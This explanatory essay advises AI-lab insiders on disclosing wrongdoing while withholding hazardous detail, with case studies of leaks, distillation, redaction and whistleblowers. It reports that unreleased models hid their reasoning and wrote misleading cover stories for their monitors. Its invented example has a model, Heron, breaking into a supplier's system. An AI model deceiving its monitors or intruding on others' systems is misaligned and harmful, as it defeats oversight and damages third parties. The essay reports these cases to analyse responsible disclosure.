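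Security clearances would also exclude many of the people best able to do the work. American labs employ experts from many countries, and would have to seek exemptions or reserve important research for American staff. One of Reuters' sources said that the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and forbid them to see it.

### What the leaks gave attackers and the public

Attackers had reasons to investigate before any of the leaks. In September, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) publicly argued that AI might break the mathematical assumptions behind encryption. By 28 November, *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) had discussed speculation that labs were withholding results too dangerous to publish, though Cook saw a reason to doubt it. On 2 December, the government confirmed that AI companies had found something, and such news encourages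 others to look.

None of the press reports described a method. The most useful detail for a hostile government may have been VandeHei's remark about computing power, because it suggests that the labs saw cost as a main remaining obstacle. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him that P-256, a common elliptic curve, was broken. His claim was more specific than anything officials had said, but it largely confirmed what Valsorda had already inferred from the NSA's guidance.

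Because Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, a third capable lab might well do so without help. This limits how much lead time the leaks could have given an attacker and makes an early warning to defenders more valuable. The weaknesses may still have been hard to find. The two companies have some of the world's most capable models and may have used similar approaches, and neither has said how much effort the discoveries took. A group with weaker models could need much longer.

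Reports of a pause may have helped rival labs more than attackers. A foreign lab that learns its American competitors have stopped might hurry to overtake them. Reuters' sources also indicated how long the pause had lasted, a detail they could have left out without weakening their account of the NSA's request.

The leaks are harder to blame for the alarm in financial markets. Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography, lost more than 20% of its value, according to Wheatley. Reuters linked the fall to the official announcement of 2 December, although rumours and press reports had been circulating for days.

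The leaks, unlike the official statements, revealed that a spy agency had asked private companies to stop a line of scientific research and that the administration was blocking some AI models without saying so. Citizens and legislators can judge whether the government should have such powers without knowing anything about the weaknesses. Reuters' sources also described the proposed rules while the NSA was still considering them, which gave cryptographers and companies a chance to object before the rules took effect.

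## Weighing what a disclosure gives away

Most disclosures provide some evidence and create some hazard. Reuters' sources could have described the NSA's proposed rules without saying how long the labs had paused, but the Astra sources could hardly have let outside experts test their concern without naming recurrent depth. A discloser has to weigh the evidence each detail adds against the hazard it adds.

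### The detail-by-detail comparison

Evidence matters because it can lead someone to correct a problem. The benefit of including a detail is the increase in the chance of a correction, multiplied by the harm the correction would avert. The detail is worth including if this benefit exceeds the expected harm from releasing it.

The researcher in the opening example has files that prove managers skipped safety tests but also describe a new training method. Suppose that a correction would avert harm worth 100, and that publishing the description has a hazard of 20. (The unit doesn't matter as long as she uses the same one throughout.)

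In the first case, she also has the test schedule and an email in which a manager admits ignoring it. The description of the method adds little to this proof, so it raises the chance of a correction only from 0.30 to 0.35. Including it gains 0.05 × 100 = 5, which is less than 20, so she should take it out.

In the second case, the managers admit that they skipped the tests but say the method couldn't have made the model dangerous. Only the description of the method shows that they are wrong. Including it raises the chance of a correction from 0.05 to 0.50 and gains 45, so she should keep it in the disclosure, preferably giving it to a regulator under seal.

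| Case | Chance without the detail | Chance with it | Gain | Hazard | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case, published | 0.30 | 0.35 | 5 | 20 | −15 |
| Second case, published | 0.05 | 0.50 | 45 | 20 | +25 |
| Second case, under seal | 0.05 | 0.45 | 40 | 2 | +38 |

The last row assumes that the seal removes most of the hazard, but not all of it, because regulators can leak too. It also assumes that a correction is slightly less likely without public pressure. If the seal is that reliable, even the first case might justify a sealed copy, since a gain of 5 exceeds a hazard of 2.

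The result also depends on how serious the misconduct is. If a correction would avert harm worth 1,000, the description in the first case would gain 50, and she could justify publishing it. She may therefore be tempted to exaggerate the harm, so she should settle on that figure before she looks at what she would like to include.

A detail's value as evidence and the hazard it poses also depend on what else is disclosed. If two emails prove the same missed deadline, the second adds almost nothing. But two halves of a method may be useless separately and dangerous together. After judging the details one at a time, she needs to check what a hostile reader could do with all of them.

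Sometimes a less dangerous detail proves the same point. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises people who find weaknesses in the software that screens orders for synthetic DNA. It recommends taking as few steps as possible towards an actual biological hazard when demonstrating the problem, because making the dangerous organism would create new risks. By the same reasoning, an employee who wants to prove that a model can write working attack code could provide an independent tester's success rate and leave out the code.

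### Estimating the hazard

Six questions help with the hazard side of the comparison:

| Question | Lower hazard | Higher hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Does the audience already know it? | Academics published the idea years ago | Only one lab knows it |
| How specific is it? | "The model found a serious flaw" | Working attack code |
| What else does someone need to use it? | Thousands of chips, rare data and expert engineers | A laptop |
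| Who gains most? | Labs that would soon have found it themselves | Criminals who could never have found it |
| Do defenders gain too? | They can install a fix | They have no defence |
| Can anyone undo the harm? | A password that the lab can change | Model weights |

People often assume too quickly that a disclosure will help defenders. When OpenAI announced its GPT-2 language model in February 2019, it withheld the full weights for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied that openness helps defenders, as it does when researchers publish software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned against applying this conclusion from computer security to AI. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because the software's maker can usually fix it quickly, and attackers have a fair chance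 of finding it on their own.

Many misuses of AI instead exploit ordinary habits that nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. This worked because people recognise one another by voice, and they have good reasons to keep doing so. Detection software might help, but it could require monitoring everyone's calls, and it would sometimes flag real people. In other fields, attackers gain nearly all the benefit from a disclosure. For example, a centrifuge blueprint helps a country enrich uranium for a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour build a better bunker.

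Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research would help misuse more than it would help prevent it. They deliberately considered only security, not the other benefits of openness, and noted that openness helps outsiders hold labs to account. Their conclusion is therefore not an argument against whistleblowing itself, but it does mean that someone who publishes a dangerous technique "to warn people" should be able to say who will use the warning and how.

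The people who gain most from a publication are in what the two researchers call a "Goldilocks zone". They are capable enough to use the information but not to discover it themselves. The zone differs for each kind of content:

- An unpublished insight most helps a strong lab that had narrowly missed it.
- Finished code helps people with less skill, because a strong lab could have written the code from the description.
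- Weights help those who couldn't afford the training.

An insider who asks only whether the leading rival would benefit may overlook a much larger group further down.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) compares many dangerous projects to puzzles that require several pieces. One piece is less hazardous when many others are missing, and the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. That piece could be something that doesn't look like a discovery, such as the practical know-how that makes a published procedure work, or information that compensates for a resource an attacker lacks, like money or equipment. In a lab's internal documents, a casual remark about why the first three training runs failed might help a rival more than the equations.

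A disclosure can also become more hazardous over time. If a technique is about to become much cheaper, a detail that only a government could exploit today may be usable by a small group in a few years, and the discloser can't take it back then.

### Counterfactual contribution

Counterfactual contribution is what a disclosure adds beyond what its audience knew or would soon have learned. Suppose a new method does harm worth 10 for each month that a rival has it early. If the rival would have found it in two months anyway, leaking it has a hazard of 20. If finding it would have taken a year, the hazard is 120, and if the rival already had it, the hazard is close to zero. (The lead-time formula applied to Astra is one way to estimate the number of months.)

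How much a disclosure gives away depends on who in the audience might misuse it. Lewis and colleagues point out that if the only likely attackers are few and sophisticated, it may be safe to share information that is easy to discover, because they probably have it already. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, most of them may be unable to make even an easy discovery on their own.

It is harder to decide whether to count the chance that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should leave this out, along with the argument that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature. If every researcher publishes because someone else will anyway, they make that prediction come true. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt.

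This is good advice for a lab or journal that makes many such decisions, but it fits a single whistleblower less well. If a detail is already in a well-known paper, removing it from her evidence protects almost nobody and may make the evidence harder to check. Lewis and colleagues likewise judge information by the capacity for harm it adds to what is already widely available. A reasonable compromise is to take into account what is already public and what attackers would discover on their own, but give little weight to a guess that another insider will leak it next month. Repeating even public facts still carries an attention hazard.

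### How secrets travel without a leak

Rivals have several other ways to learn what a lab knows. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists gossip between researchers, staff who change employers, and reconstruction from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release with limited public information. Theft is another route. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

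Borrowed ideas can replace only some of a company's own research. Epoch AI found that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs. They would hardly need to if they could simply copy other labs' findings.

Distillation gives rivals some of a model's skills without revealing how its developer produced them. A company sends questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a typical example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and trained an Alibaba model on the resulting 10,750 examples. Distillation isn't illegal, and labs routinely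 distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused those three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Zhipu, of distilling U.S. AI models. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

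The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes some of the alleged methods. The companies sent requests through resellers that hid the requests' origin, and asked models to narrate the reasoning behind answers they had already given, to recover the hidden chain of thought. The agencies also said that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure left out the cost of data it had obtained this way. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

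People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* calls it "essential" to the Chinese models' rise, based on Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

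Nathan Lambert examined Anthropic's figures in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of the exchanges, which he thought would have a negligible effect on its next model. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million and Moonshot for 3.4 million. He estimated that together these came to 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve a model in the later stages of training. He still doubted that distillation was crucial, because the best models now depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, makes the same argument and adds that Chinese companies could hire experts at home to write the training examples.

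Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation could narrow a tenfold gap several-fold but not close it.

The middle position fits the evidence best. Counts of exchanges measure how much the companies took but don't show how much their models improved as a result. Lambert wrote before the September allegations, so he may have underestimated the scale, but his point about reinforcement learning holds at any scale. US officials may have better evidence than the public does, though they also have a policy to defend, since homegrown progress would suggest that their limits on chip exports are not working.

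Distillation reduces how much a disclosure adds to what rivals could learn anyway, but much more for some details than for others. A rival can learn what a released model does well by using it, so a leak about this adds little. Outsiders can't query an unreleased model, and a model's answers alone don't reveal how the lab trained it, so details about unreleased models and training methods deserve more caution. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists the ways China benefits from American AI, including smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and returning researchers. The list doesn't include leaks to the press. This doesn't prove that such leaks are harmless, but it suggests that a lab worried about foreign rivals should be less concerned about whistleblowers than about these other channels.

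### The unilateralist's curse

A careful person will sometimes judge a dangerous detail to be safe. When several people know it, one such mistake is enough to release it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that such releases happen too often even if everyone cares only about the common good.

Suppose five insiders know a detail that is too dangerous to publish. Each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, and anyone who judges it safe will publish it. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the detail gets out about 41% of the time. With ten equally careful insiders, it would get out about 65% of the time.

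The curse works in reverse when any one person can block a disclosure. On the UN Security Council, for example, any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution that the others support. The table compares some ways of deciding, assuming that each insider also has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe and useful detail to be dangerous.

| How the five insiders decide | A dangerous detail gets out | A safe detail stays secret |
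|---|---|---|
| Each acts alone | 41% | 0.001% |
| Each acts only if a separate independent reviewer agrees | 5% | 0.02% |
| They take a majority vote | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Everyone must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

Consulting even one other person before disclosing removes most of the danger while losing almost no useful detail. Requiring everyone's permission, as a lab might prefer, replaces the error of revealing too much with that of withholding too much.

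Consultation corrects mistakes that people make independently. One insider may have misread a test result, and another may know that a supposedly public method was never published. But if everyone consulted relies on the same faulty report, they will probably all be wrong, and a vote won't help. Consultation is also a poor safeguard if the reviewers work for the lab and fear for their jobs.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that asking for advice can itself spread the hazard. An insider can reduce this risk by asking a colleague who already knows the detail, or by describing the kind of information without revealing it.

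If she can't ask anyone, she can still leave a wider margin of safety. If four colleagues know the same thing and haven't published it, that is some evidence that she is the most optimistic of the five. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how wide the margin should be in a simple model, where the true value of acting and people's errors in estimating it both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If only one person could act, she should go ahead if her estimate is above 0. If two people could act, each should do so only if her estimate is above 0.54, and if four could, only if it is above 1.

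This reasoning applies to the hazardous content, not to the evidence of wrongdoing. In the model, everyone wants what is best for the public, but colleagues who took part in the misconduct, or whose shares would lose value, have other reasons to prefer silence. Their silence is therefore little evidence of whether the public should know. If an email proves that managers broke a promise and contains nothing a rival or criminal could use, an insider has no reason to ask her colleagues whether it is hazardous.

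Bostrom and colleagues discuss the best-known objection to their argument. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions about the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the documents would presumably have voted against releasing them, so a rule of deferring to colleagues would have kept them secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful dissenters may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that a vote could include outsiders whom the decision affects. They also accept that where other pressures already make people too reluctant to act, more conformity could make things worse. Those pressures are often strong for whistleblowers, who risk their careers. Ellsberg himself withheld the volumes on secret peace negotiations because he didn't want to disrupt the talks.

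### What the Shadow Brokers release cost

The harm from a leak is rarely as visible as it was in 2017. A group called the Shadow Brokers had obtained NSA hacking tools and tried to auction them. On 14 April 2017 it published a batch that included EternalBlue, working code for breaking into Windows computers over a network. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, reportedly after the NSA warned it, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

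On 12 May, a malicious program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread from computer to computer, locking files and demanding a ransom. It reached more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack had disrupted at least 81 of the 236 hospital and health trusts in England, and estimated that they had cancelled more than 19,000 appointments as a result. The health department later put the cost to the National Health Service at £92 million.

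An earlier version of WannaCry helps show how much the leak contributed. The security company Symantec found that attackers had been using almost identical software since February 2017, but that version spread with stolen passwords and hit only a small number of organisations. The attackers already had ransomware, and the leak gave them a more effective way to spread it. They were in the Goldilocks zone, able to use EternalBlue but apparently not to develop anything like it.

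Other attackers gained less. Symantec reported in 2019 that a hacking group linked to China had been using versions of some of the NSA's tools since March 2016, a year before the leak. The NotPetya attack in June 2017 also used EternalBlue and caused damage that the White House put at $10 billion, but it spread with stolen passwords as well, so only part of that damage was due to the leak.

The public did have an interest in learning from the release that the NSA had kept a serious flaw in Windows secret, reportedly for more than five years, while users remained exposed to anyone else who found it. A whistleblower could have supported this claim by naming the affected software, giving the dates when the agency used the flaw, and having an expert examine the code privately and confirm it. Publishing the code added little to that evidence and created most of the hazard.

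### How uncertain these estimates are

Even in hindsight, estimates of WannaCry's worldwide cost range from hundreds of millions of dollars to about $4 billion. The total also depended on luck, because a British researcher found a way to stop the software within hours. A discloser has to estimate the harm in advance. She has even less information about the chance that her evidence will lead to a correction, because nobody has reliable figures for how often a particular email or test result changes a regulator's decision.

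She can still use the numbers to work out how wrong her hazard estimate would have to be to change the decision. In the first case, where the description of the method gained 5, removing it is right unless the true hazard is less than a quarter of her estimate. In the second, where it gained 45, keeping it is right unless the true hazard is more than 2.25 times her estimate. If a modest change in the gain or the hazard would reverse the answer, she should look for a vaguer version, a sealed route or a second opinion before relying on the calculation.

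She should also use the average hazard, not the most likely one. A hazard of 20 could mean a 90% chance of a harm of 5 and a 10% chance of a harm of 155. If she considered only the likely outcome, a detail with a benefit of 15 would look worth publishing, even though on average it would do more harm than good. This is one reason Lewis and colleagues see uncertainty about a hazard as a cause for caution, not reassurance.

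But caution can also be a mistake, as one of their own examples shows. Researchers who thought they had found a new type of botulinum toxin reported that no existing antitoxin worked against it. They withheld its genetic sequence so that nobody could use it as a weapon, but this also severely limited how many other groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacteria, they found that an existing antitoxin did work.

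## Separating evidence of wrongdoing from hazardous detail

A discloser's case often needs fewer dangerous details than her first draft contains. She can find out which ones it needs in five steps:

1. State the allegation in one sentence, without technical terms.
2. List what she has to prove. Most allegations have four parts: the lab had a duty, it breached that duty, someone responsible knew, and the breach did harm or could have done.
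3. Find the least revealing proof of each part.
4. Mark every remaining fact by its kind of content: news that something works, a technique, model weights or a dangerous result.
5. Remove each marked fact, blur it or seal it.

The duty can come from a lab's public promises as well as from law. Proof of knowledge matters because it distinguishes misconduct from a mistake. In the last step, she removes any fact that proves nothing. If a rougher version of a fact proves the same point, she blurs it, for example by giving a range instead of a number, a month instead of a day, or a category instead of a name. If only the exact version proves the point, she seals it. The numerical comparison of benefit and hazard can settle doubtful cases.

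### A worked example

Suppose the researcher in the opening example works for an invented lab called Larkfield, which has trained a model called Heron with a secret method. Her first draft reads:

> Larkfield's safety policy, published in March, says that if a model succeeds in more than 30% of simulated break-ins, an outside team will test it before staff can use it. We trained Heron with branch replay, which rewinds each failed break-in to the last step that worked and trains the model on new attempts from there. Training on 6,000 chips for 11 days raised its success rate from 12% to 61%. The outside team was due to start on 22 June. On 12 June the head of research wrote to the head of safety: "I know we promised to wait for the outside test, but branch replay puts us months ahead and I want everyone using Heron on Monday." The access log shows that staff could use Heron from 15 June, and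 that its weights are in the folder heron-final on the server vault-7. On 2 July Heron broke into a supplier's payroll system. It sent the login page an impossible date, which made the page skip the password check.

Her allegation is that Larkfield let staff use a model before the outside test it had promised. She can prove each part of this with very little:

| What she has to prove | Least revealing proof |
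|---|---|
| Duty | The published policy |
| Breach | Heron scored above 30%, and staff could use it a week before the outside team was due |
| Knowledge | The first half of the manager's sentence |
| Consequence | The date of the break-in, which the supplier can confirm |

She then marks what is left:

| Remaining fact | Kind of content | What she does with it |
|---|---|---|
| The name of branch replay and how it works | Technique | Seals it |
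| The number of chips and days | Technique | Removes it |
| The rise from 12% to 61% | News that something works | Blurs it to "above the limit" |
| The manager's claim to be months ahead | News that something works | Seals it with the full email |
| The location of the weights | Model weights | Removes it |
| How Heron got past the login page | Dangerous result | Tells the supplier and seals it |

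The public version now reads:

> Larkfield's safety policy, published in March, requires an outside team to test any model that succeeds in more than 30% of simulated break-ins, and staff cannot use the model until that happens. On 12 June the head of research wrote to the head of safety, "I know we promised to wait for the outside test". On 15 June the lab gave staff access to a model that had exceeded the limit, a week before the outside team was due to start. On 2 July the model broke into another company's computer system, and that company can confirm the date. An investigator can ask Larkfield for the 12 June email, the model's access log and its score in the simulated break-ins. The regulator has a sealed copy of the email and the test results.

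The exact dates have to stay. If she changed both to "June", readers couldn't tell whether staff got the model before or after the test. Shortening the quotation is riskier, because cutting a sentence in half can change its meaning. The regulator can check the sealed copy to confirm that the missing half gives the manager's motive and doesn't take back the admission.

She seals the description of branch replay in case Larkfield argues that the method couldn't have made Heron dangerous. She doesn't share the storage location with anyone, since no question about the missed test depends on it. The public version is still somewhat hazardous because rivals can learn from it that Larkfield has a model above the 30% limit. She can't remove that fact without removing the reason a test was required. But rivals don't learn how far above the limit Heron scored, or that a new training method was responsible.

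The researcher rewrote her draft instead of blacking out words. The historian Wellerstein (2013) points out in *The Problem of Redaction* that a black bar shows readers the context of a secret, its approximate length and where to look for it. Even a word beside the gap can reveal whether the missing term is singular or plural. One of his readers recalled a business document in which someone had replaced every letter of people's names with an X, which preserved the length of each first and last name.

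She should also give the same public version to everyone. Wellerstein received two copies of a 1970 document about nuclear secrecy in response to separate requests. One reviewer had released the top passage and withheld the bottom one, and the other had done the reverse, so he could read both. Chuck Hansen, a researcher who collected nuclear documents, stapled such copies together to compare them page by page. If Larkfield's researcher gave one newspaper the score and another the name of the method, a rival could combine the two.

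Separating the hazardous part is easier if the writer plans for it from the start. American officials in the early nuclear age sometimes left the numbers out of a document and kept them on a separate sheet in a safe. An employee who thinks she may have to report a problem can likewise keep her notes on missed deadlines apart from her notes on the technology.

### Tools for proving more while revealing less

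The last paragraph of the researcher's public version names the records that would prove her case. An investigator with the power to demand those records can get them directly from Larkfield, so the researcher may not need to copy them. But a journalist has no such power, and the lab might alter or delete a record once it knows someone is looking for it.

A cryptographic hash makes alteration easier to detect. The researcher calculates the hash of the email file and publishes only that code. If an investigator later obtains Larkfield's copy and its hash matches, the lab hasn't changed the email since she published the code. The hashes match only if the two files are identical, so she must hash the original file, not a retyped version.

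A hash can reveal a secret that is easy to guess. Suppose a whistleblower publishes the hash of the sentence "Heron's success rate was 61%". A reader who guesses the wording can calculate the hash for every whole number from 0 to 100 and see which one matches. She can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before calculating the hash, and keeping that number with the sealed copy. The hash also doesn't show that a document is genuine, because she could have forged the document before she calculated the hash. It becomes strong evidence only when it matches a copy from someone else.

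Before disclosing anything, an insider may want to know whether outside experts would share her concern. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI insiders, offers a service for this. According to AIWI's *Third Opinion*, the insider anonymously submits a question that contains no confidential information. Staff help refine the question, find independent experts, pass back their answers, and delete the conversation after 21 days of inactivity.

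AIWI gives the example of Tom, who works at an invented lab that doesn't publish its test results. He first asks, "Should my lab publish their model evals?" The staff help him ask instead what any lab should consider when deciding whether to publish such results, and what leading labs have done. He gets answers over about three weeks and applies them to facts that only he knows. To check that a question is general enough, AIWI suggests asking whether a knowledgeable colleague who saw it could identify the source.

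Larkfield's researcher could ask when, if ever, a lab would be justified in giving staff a model before a promised outside test. She shouldn't ask whether rewinding failed break-ins makes a model more dangerous, even if nobody could trace the question to her. The experts promise not to share questions, but they may use them to inform their own research, so a question that contains the method could spread it. Keeping the question general also makes the answer less specific, and three weeks is a long wait if the danger is immediate.

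An insider who has documents but isn't ready to go public may be able to deposit them with someone else. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes a nonprofit called Psst.org that lets people deposit information and get help "without having to go full 'whistleblower'". The safety of a deposit depends on the organisation that holds it, so the insider should still remove anything that her case will never need.

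Similar limits appear in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which considers how countries could check that others are following shared rules. One option is to let employees of AI companies speak privately with inspectors, after the companies and inspectors agree on what employees may reveal. An employee could describe a possible violation in general terms and say where to look for more evidence, but couldn't transfer digital copies of models, data or code except through technology that keeps them confidential.

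Baker and colleagues also describe a way to check a company's records without taking them away. The company loads them onto a computer, and an employee reads the parts related to her work. Representatives of both sides supervise her but can't see the screen. She then tells the inspectors whether the records match what she knows, and they may take away a hash to check that the company shows the same records elsewhere. Every employee's visit lasts the same amount of time, so the company can't identify a whistleblower by how long she stayed.

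The employee in this arrangement reveals little more than whether the company told the truth. The two sides would also agree on which questions inspectors may ask, so employees could tell the company if inspectors were seeking trade secrets. The arrangement is only a proposal, and Baker and colleagues accept that a company might defeat it by limiting a violation to a few loyal people willing to lie.

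### Aschenbrenner's safety document

A writer may remove what he thinks is sensitive from a document, and others may still think it contains confidential information. *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* (Woo and Palazzolo) reported that OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and a colleague, but it wasn't clear what information the two had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner gave his own account in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

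He said he had written down ideas about the safety and security measures labs would need on the way to AGI, and shared them with three outside researchers for feedback. Before sharing the document, he removed a reference to a future computing cluster. It still linked to internal slides, which the outside readers couldn't open. He said OpenAI staff often shared safety ideas this way.

When Aschenbrenner asked which part was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a single line, which mentioned planning for AGI by 2027–2028 and the absence of timelines for preparedness. He replied that OpenAI had already published a four-year planning horizon when it announced its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. The team began in 2023, so anyone could have worked out 2027. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* gives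 the same account of the disputed line. According to Futurism, OpenAI told Business Insider that it disagreed with his characterisation of its work, but this did not establish what was in the document.

If his account is right, rivals could have learned almost nothing from the line. At most, they could have learned how soon OpenAI expected to succeed, and he could have made that less precise by replacing the years with "within the decade". If the words about preparedness meant that OpenAI had a date in mind for AGI but none for its safety measures, they were evidence about the company's conduct, and a safety researcher would have had good reason to keep them. OpenAI may have had a fair objection to an employee deciding for himself what was confidential, but that objection doesn't depend on whether the information was hazardous.

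Aschenbrenner had also written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its weights or algorithmic secrets. A list of such weaknesses could help a thief if it got out, but he said he had sent the memo only to colleagues, managers and, after a serious security incident, a couple of board members. He received a formal warning for sending it to the board, and said the company later told him that this was why it had dismissed him instead of giving him another warning.

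### Two warnings with almost no technical detail

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent about three years in research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The posts described no training method or specific test result, so they gave a rival lab very little to use.

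Readers could check some things about Coxon himself. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gave up money by leaving. This makes it less likely that he was exaggerating AI's power to promote the company, as some sceptics suspect AI firms of doing. His colleagues also supported part of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, confirmed that staff earnestly believe AI could kill everyone, and he put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that more senior employees were generally more worried.

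These replies are good evidence of what people at Anthropic believe, but much weaker evidence that the company was neglecting safety, because Coxon's statement identified no broken promise, skipped test or decision that a regulator could investigate. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". Coxon could have answered such critics better by naming a safety measure that managers had rejected in order to release a model sooner, and this need not have revealed how the model worked.

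The second warning came on 24 November, when Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* that more than two dozen sources had described a growing fear inside Anthropic and OpenAI that their unreleased models were too dangerous to release. The sources said the models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

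The article didn't include test results or the names of the models that had behaved in this way. Rivals could learn from it that both companies had much stronger models than they had released, but this was no longer much of a secret. Anthropic's announcement about the Riemann hypothesis had already shown what an unreleased version of Claude could do.

Two dozen sources are more persuasive than one, but many of them might have seen the same test report or heard about it from the same colleague. The sources could have said how often a model gave a false account of its reasoning, whether the company had set a limit in advance, and whether staff kept using the model after it exceeded that limit. These facts describe how the company handled a risk but wouldn't help a rival train a better model.

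### What vagueness costs

An allegation with little detail may be almost as likely to be true of a careful lab as of a careless one. Suppose that nine out of ten careless labs have employees who are frightened of the lab's models, and so do eight out of ten careful labs. A report of frightened employees then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. A reader who started with a 50% chance that the lab was careless should raise it to only about 53%.

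By contrast, suppose half of careless labs have given staff a model before a promised test, but only one in fifty careful labs has. Proof that a lab did this has a likelihood ratio of 25 and raises the chance that the lab is careless to 96%. The numbers are invented, but they show why Larkfield's researcher should keep the two dates even if she removes everything else.

Vague accusations are also unfair to a lab that has done nothing wrong. If the researcher has her dates wrong, Larkfield can show that the outside test took place before 15 June, but no company can produce a document that disproves a report that its employees are afraid. The companies answered Mills in equally general terms. OpenAI's spokesperson mentioned new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson agreed that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company had delayed training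 a recent model to allow for more security. Readers couldn't tell whether either measure dealt with the problems the sources had described.

A regulator can review a sealed copy that keeps some of the detail removed from the public version, then tell the public whether the evidence supports the allegation. Other people still have to trust the regulator's conclusion, so this works badly where they have reason to think the regulator is too close to the lab.

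### When readers can work out what is missing

In 1978 the editors of The Progressive, a small American political magazine, asked the freelance writer Howard Morland for an article about secrecy in the nuclear weapons programme. He had taken only a few science courses at university. After six months of reading, interviews and visits to weapons facilities, he worked out a design for the hydrogen bomb and included it in his draft.

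The magazine sent the draft to four scientists at Argonne National Laboratory. In *Born Secret*, their later book about the case, DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues (1981) recall thinking that Morland could make his argument with much less specific detail. They couldn't tell how closely his diagrams matched a real weapon. The draft gave none of the sizes or exact shapes that a builder would need, and they estimated that turning it into a bomb would take a large country and billions of dollars. One of them, George Stanford, still worried that the article might encourage someone to start a weapons programme.

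The managing editor, Sam Day, wanted to keep the design in the article because it was part of his evidence. He thought the mystery around the bomb kept the public out of the debate without stopping capable governments from building one. If a writer with little training could work out the design, that supported his case. The magazine could have asked cleared experts to examine the article privately and report only whether Morland had succeeded. But even a "yes" would have shown other countries that Morland's approach was sound.

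When the government sued in March 1979 to stop The Progressive from publishing Morland's article, its officials' sworn statements likewise implied that the design was substantially correct. Scientists at Argonne complained in a letter to a senator that nobody could have learned this from unclassified sources. The Department of Energy then classified the letter, but a student newspaper printed it anyway. In September, another newspaper printed a letter in which Hansen described a design he had put together from public information. The government dropped its case, and The Progressive published the article in November, after a delay of about six months.

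A lab can inadvertently confirm hazardous details when a journalist shows it a draft. If it objects to one technical paragraph and ignores the rest, it indicates that the paragraph is accurate. It would reveal less by answering the allegations and declining to comment on any technical claim, true or false. The journalist can ask whether the lab skipped a test without asking it to mark the sensitive passages.

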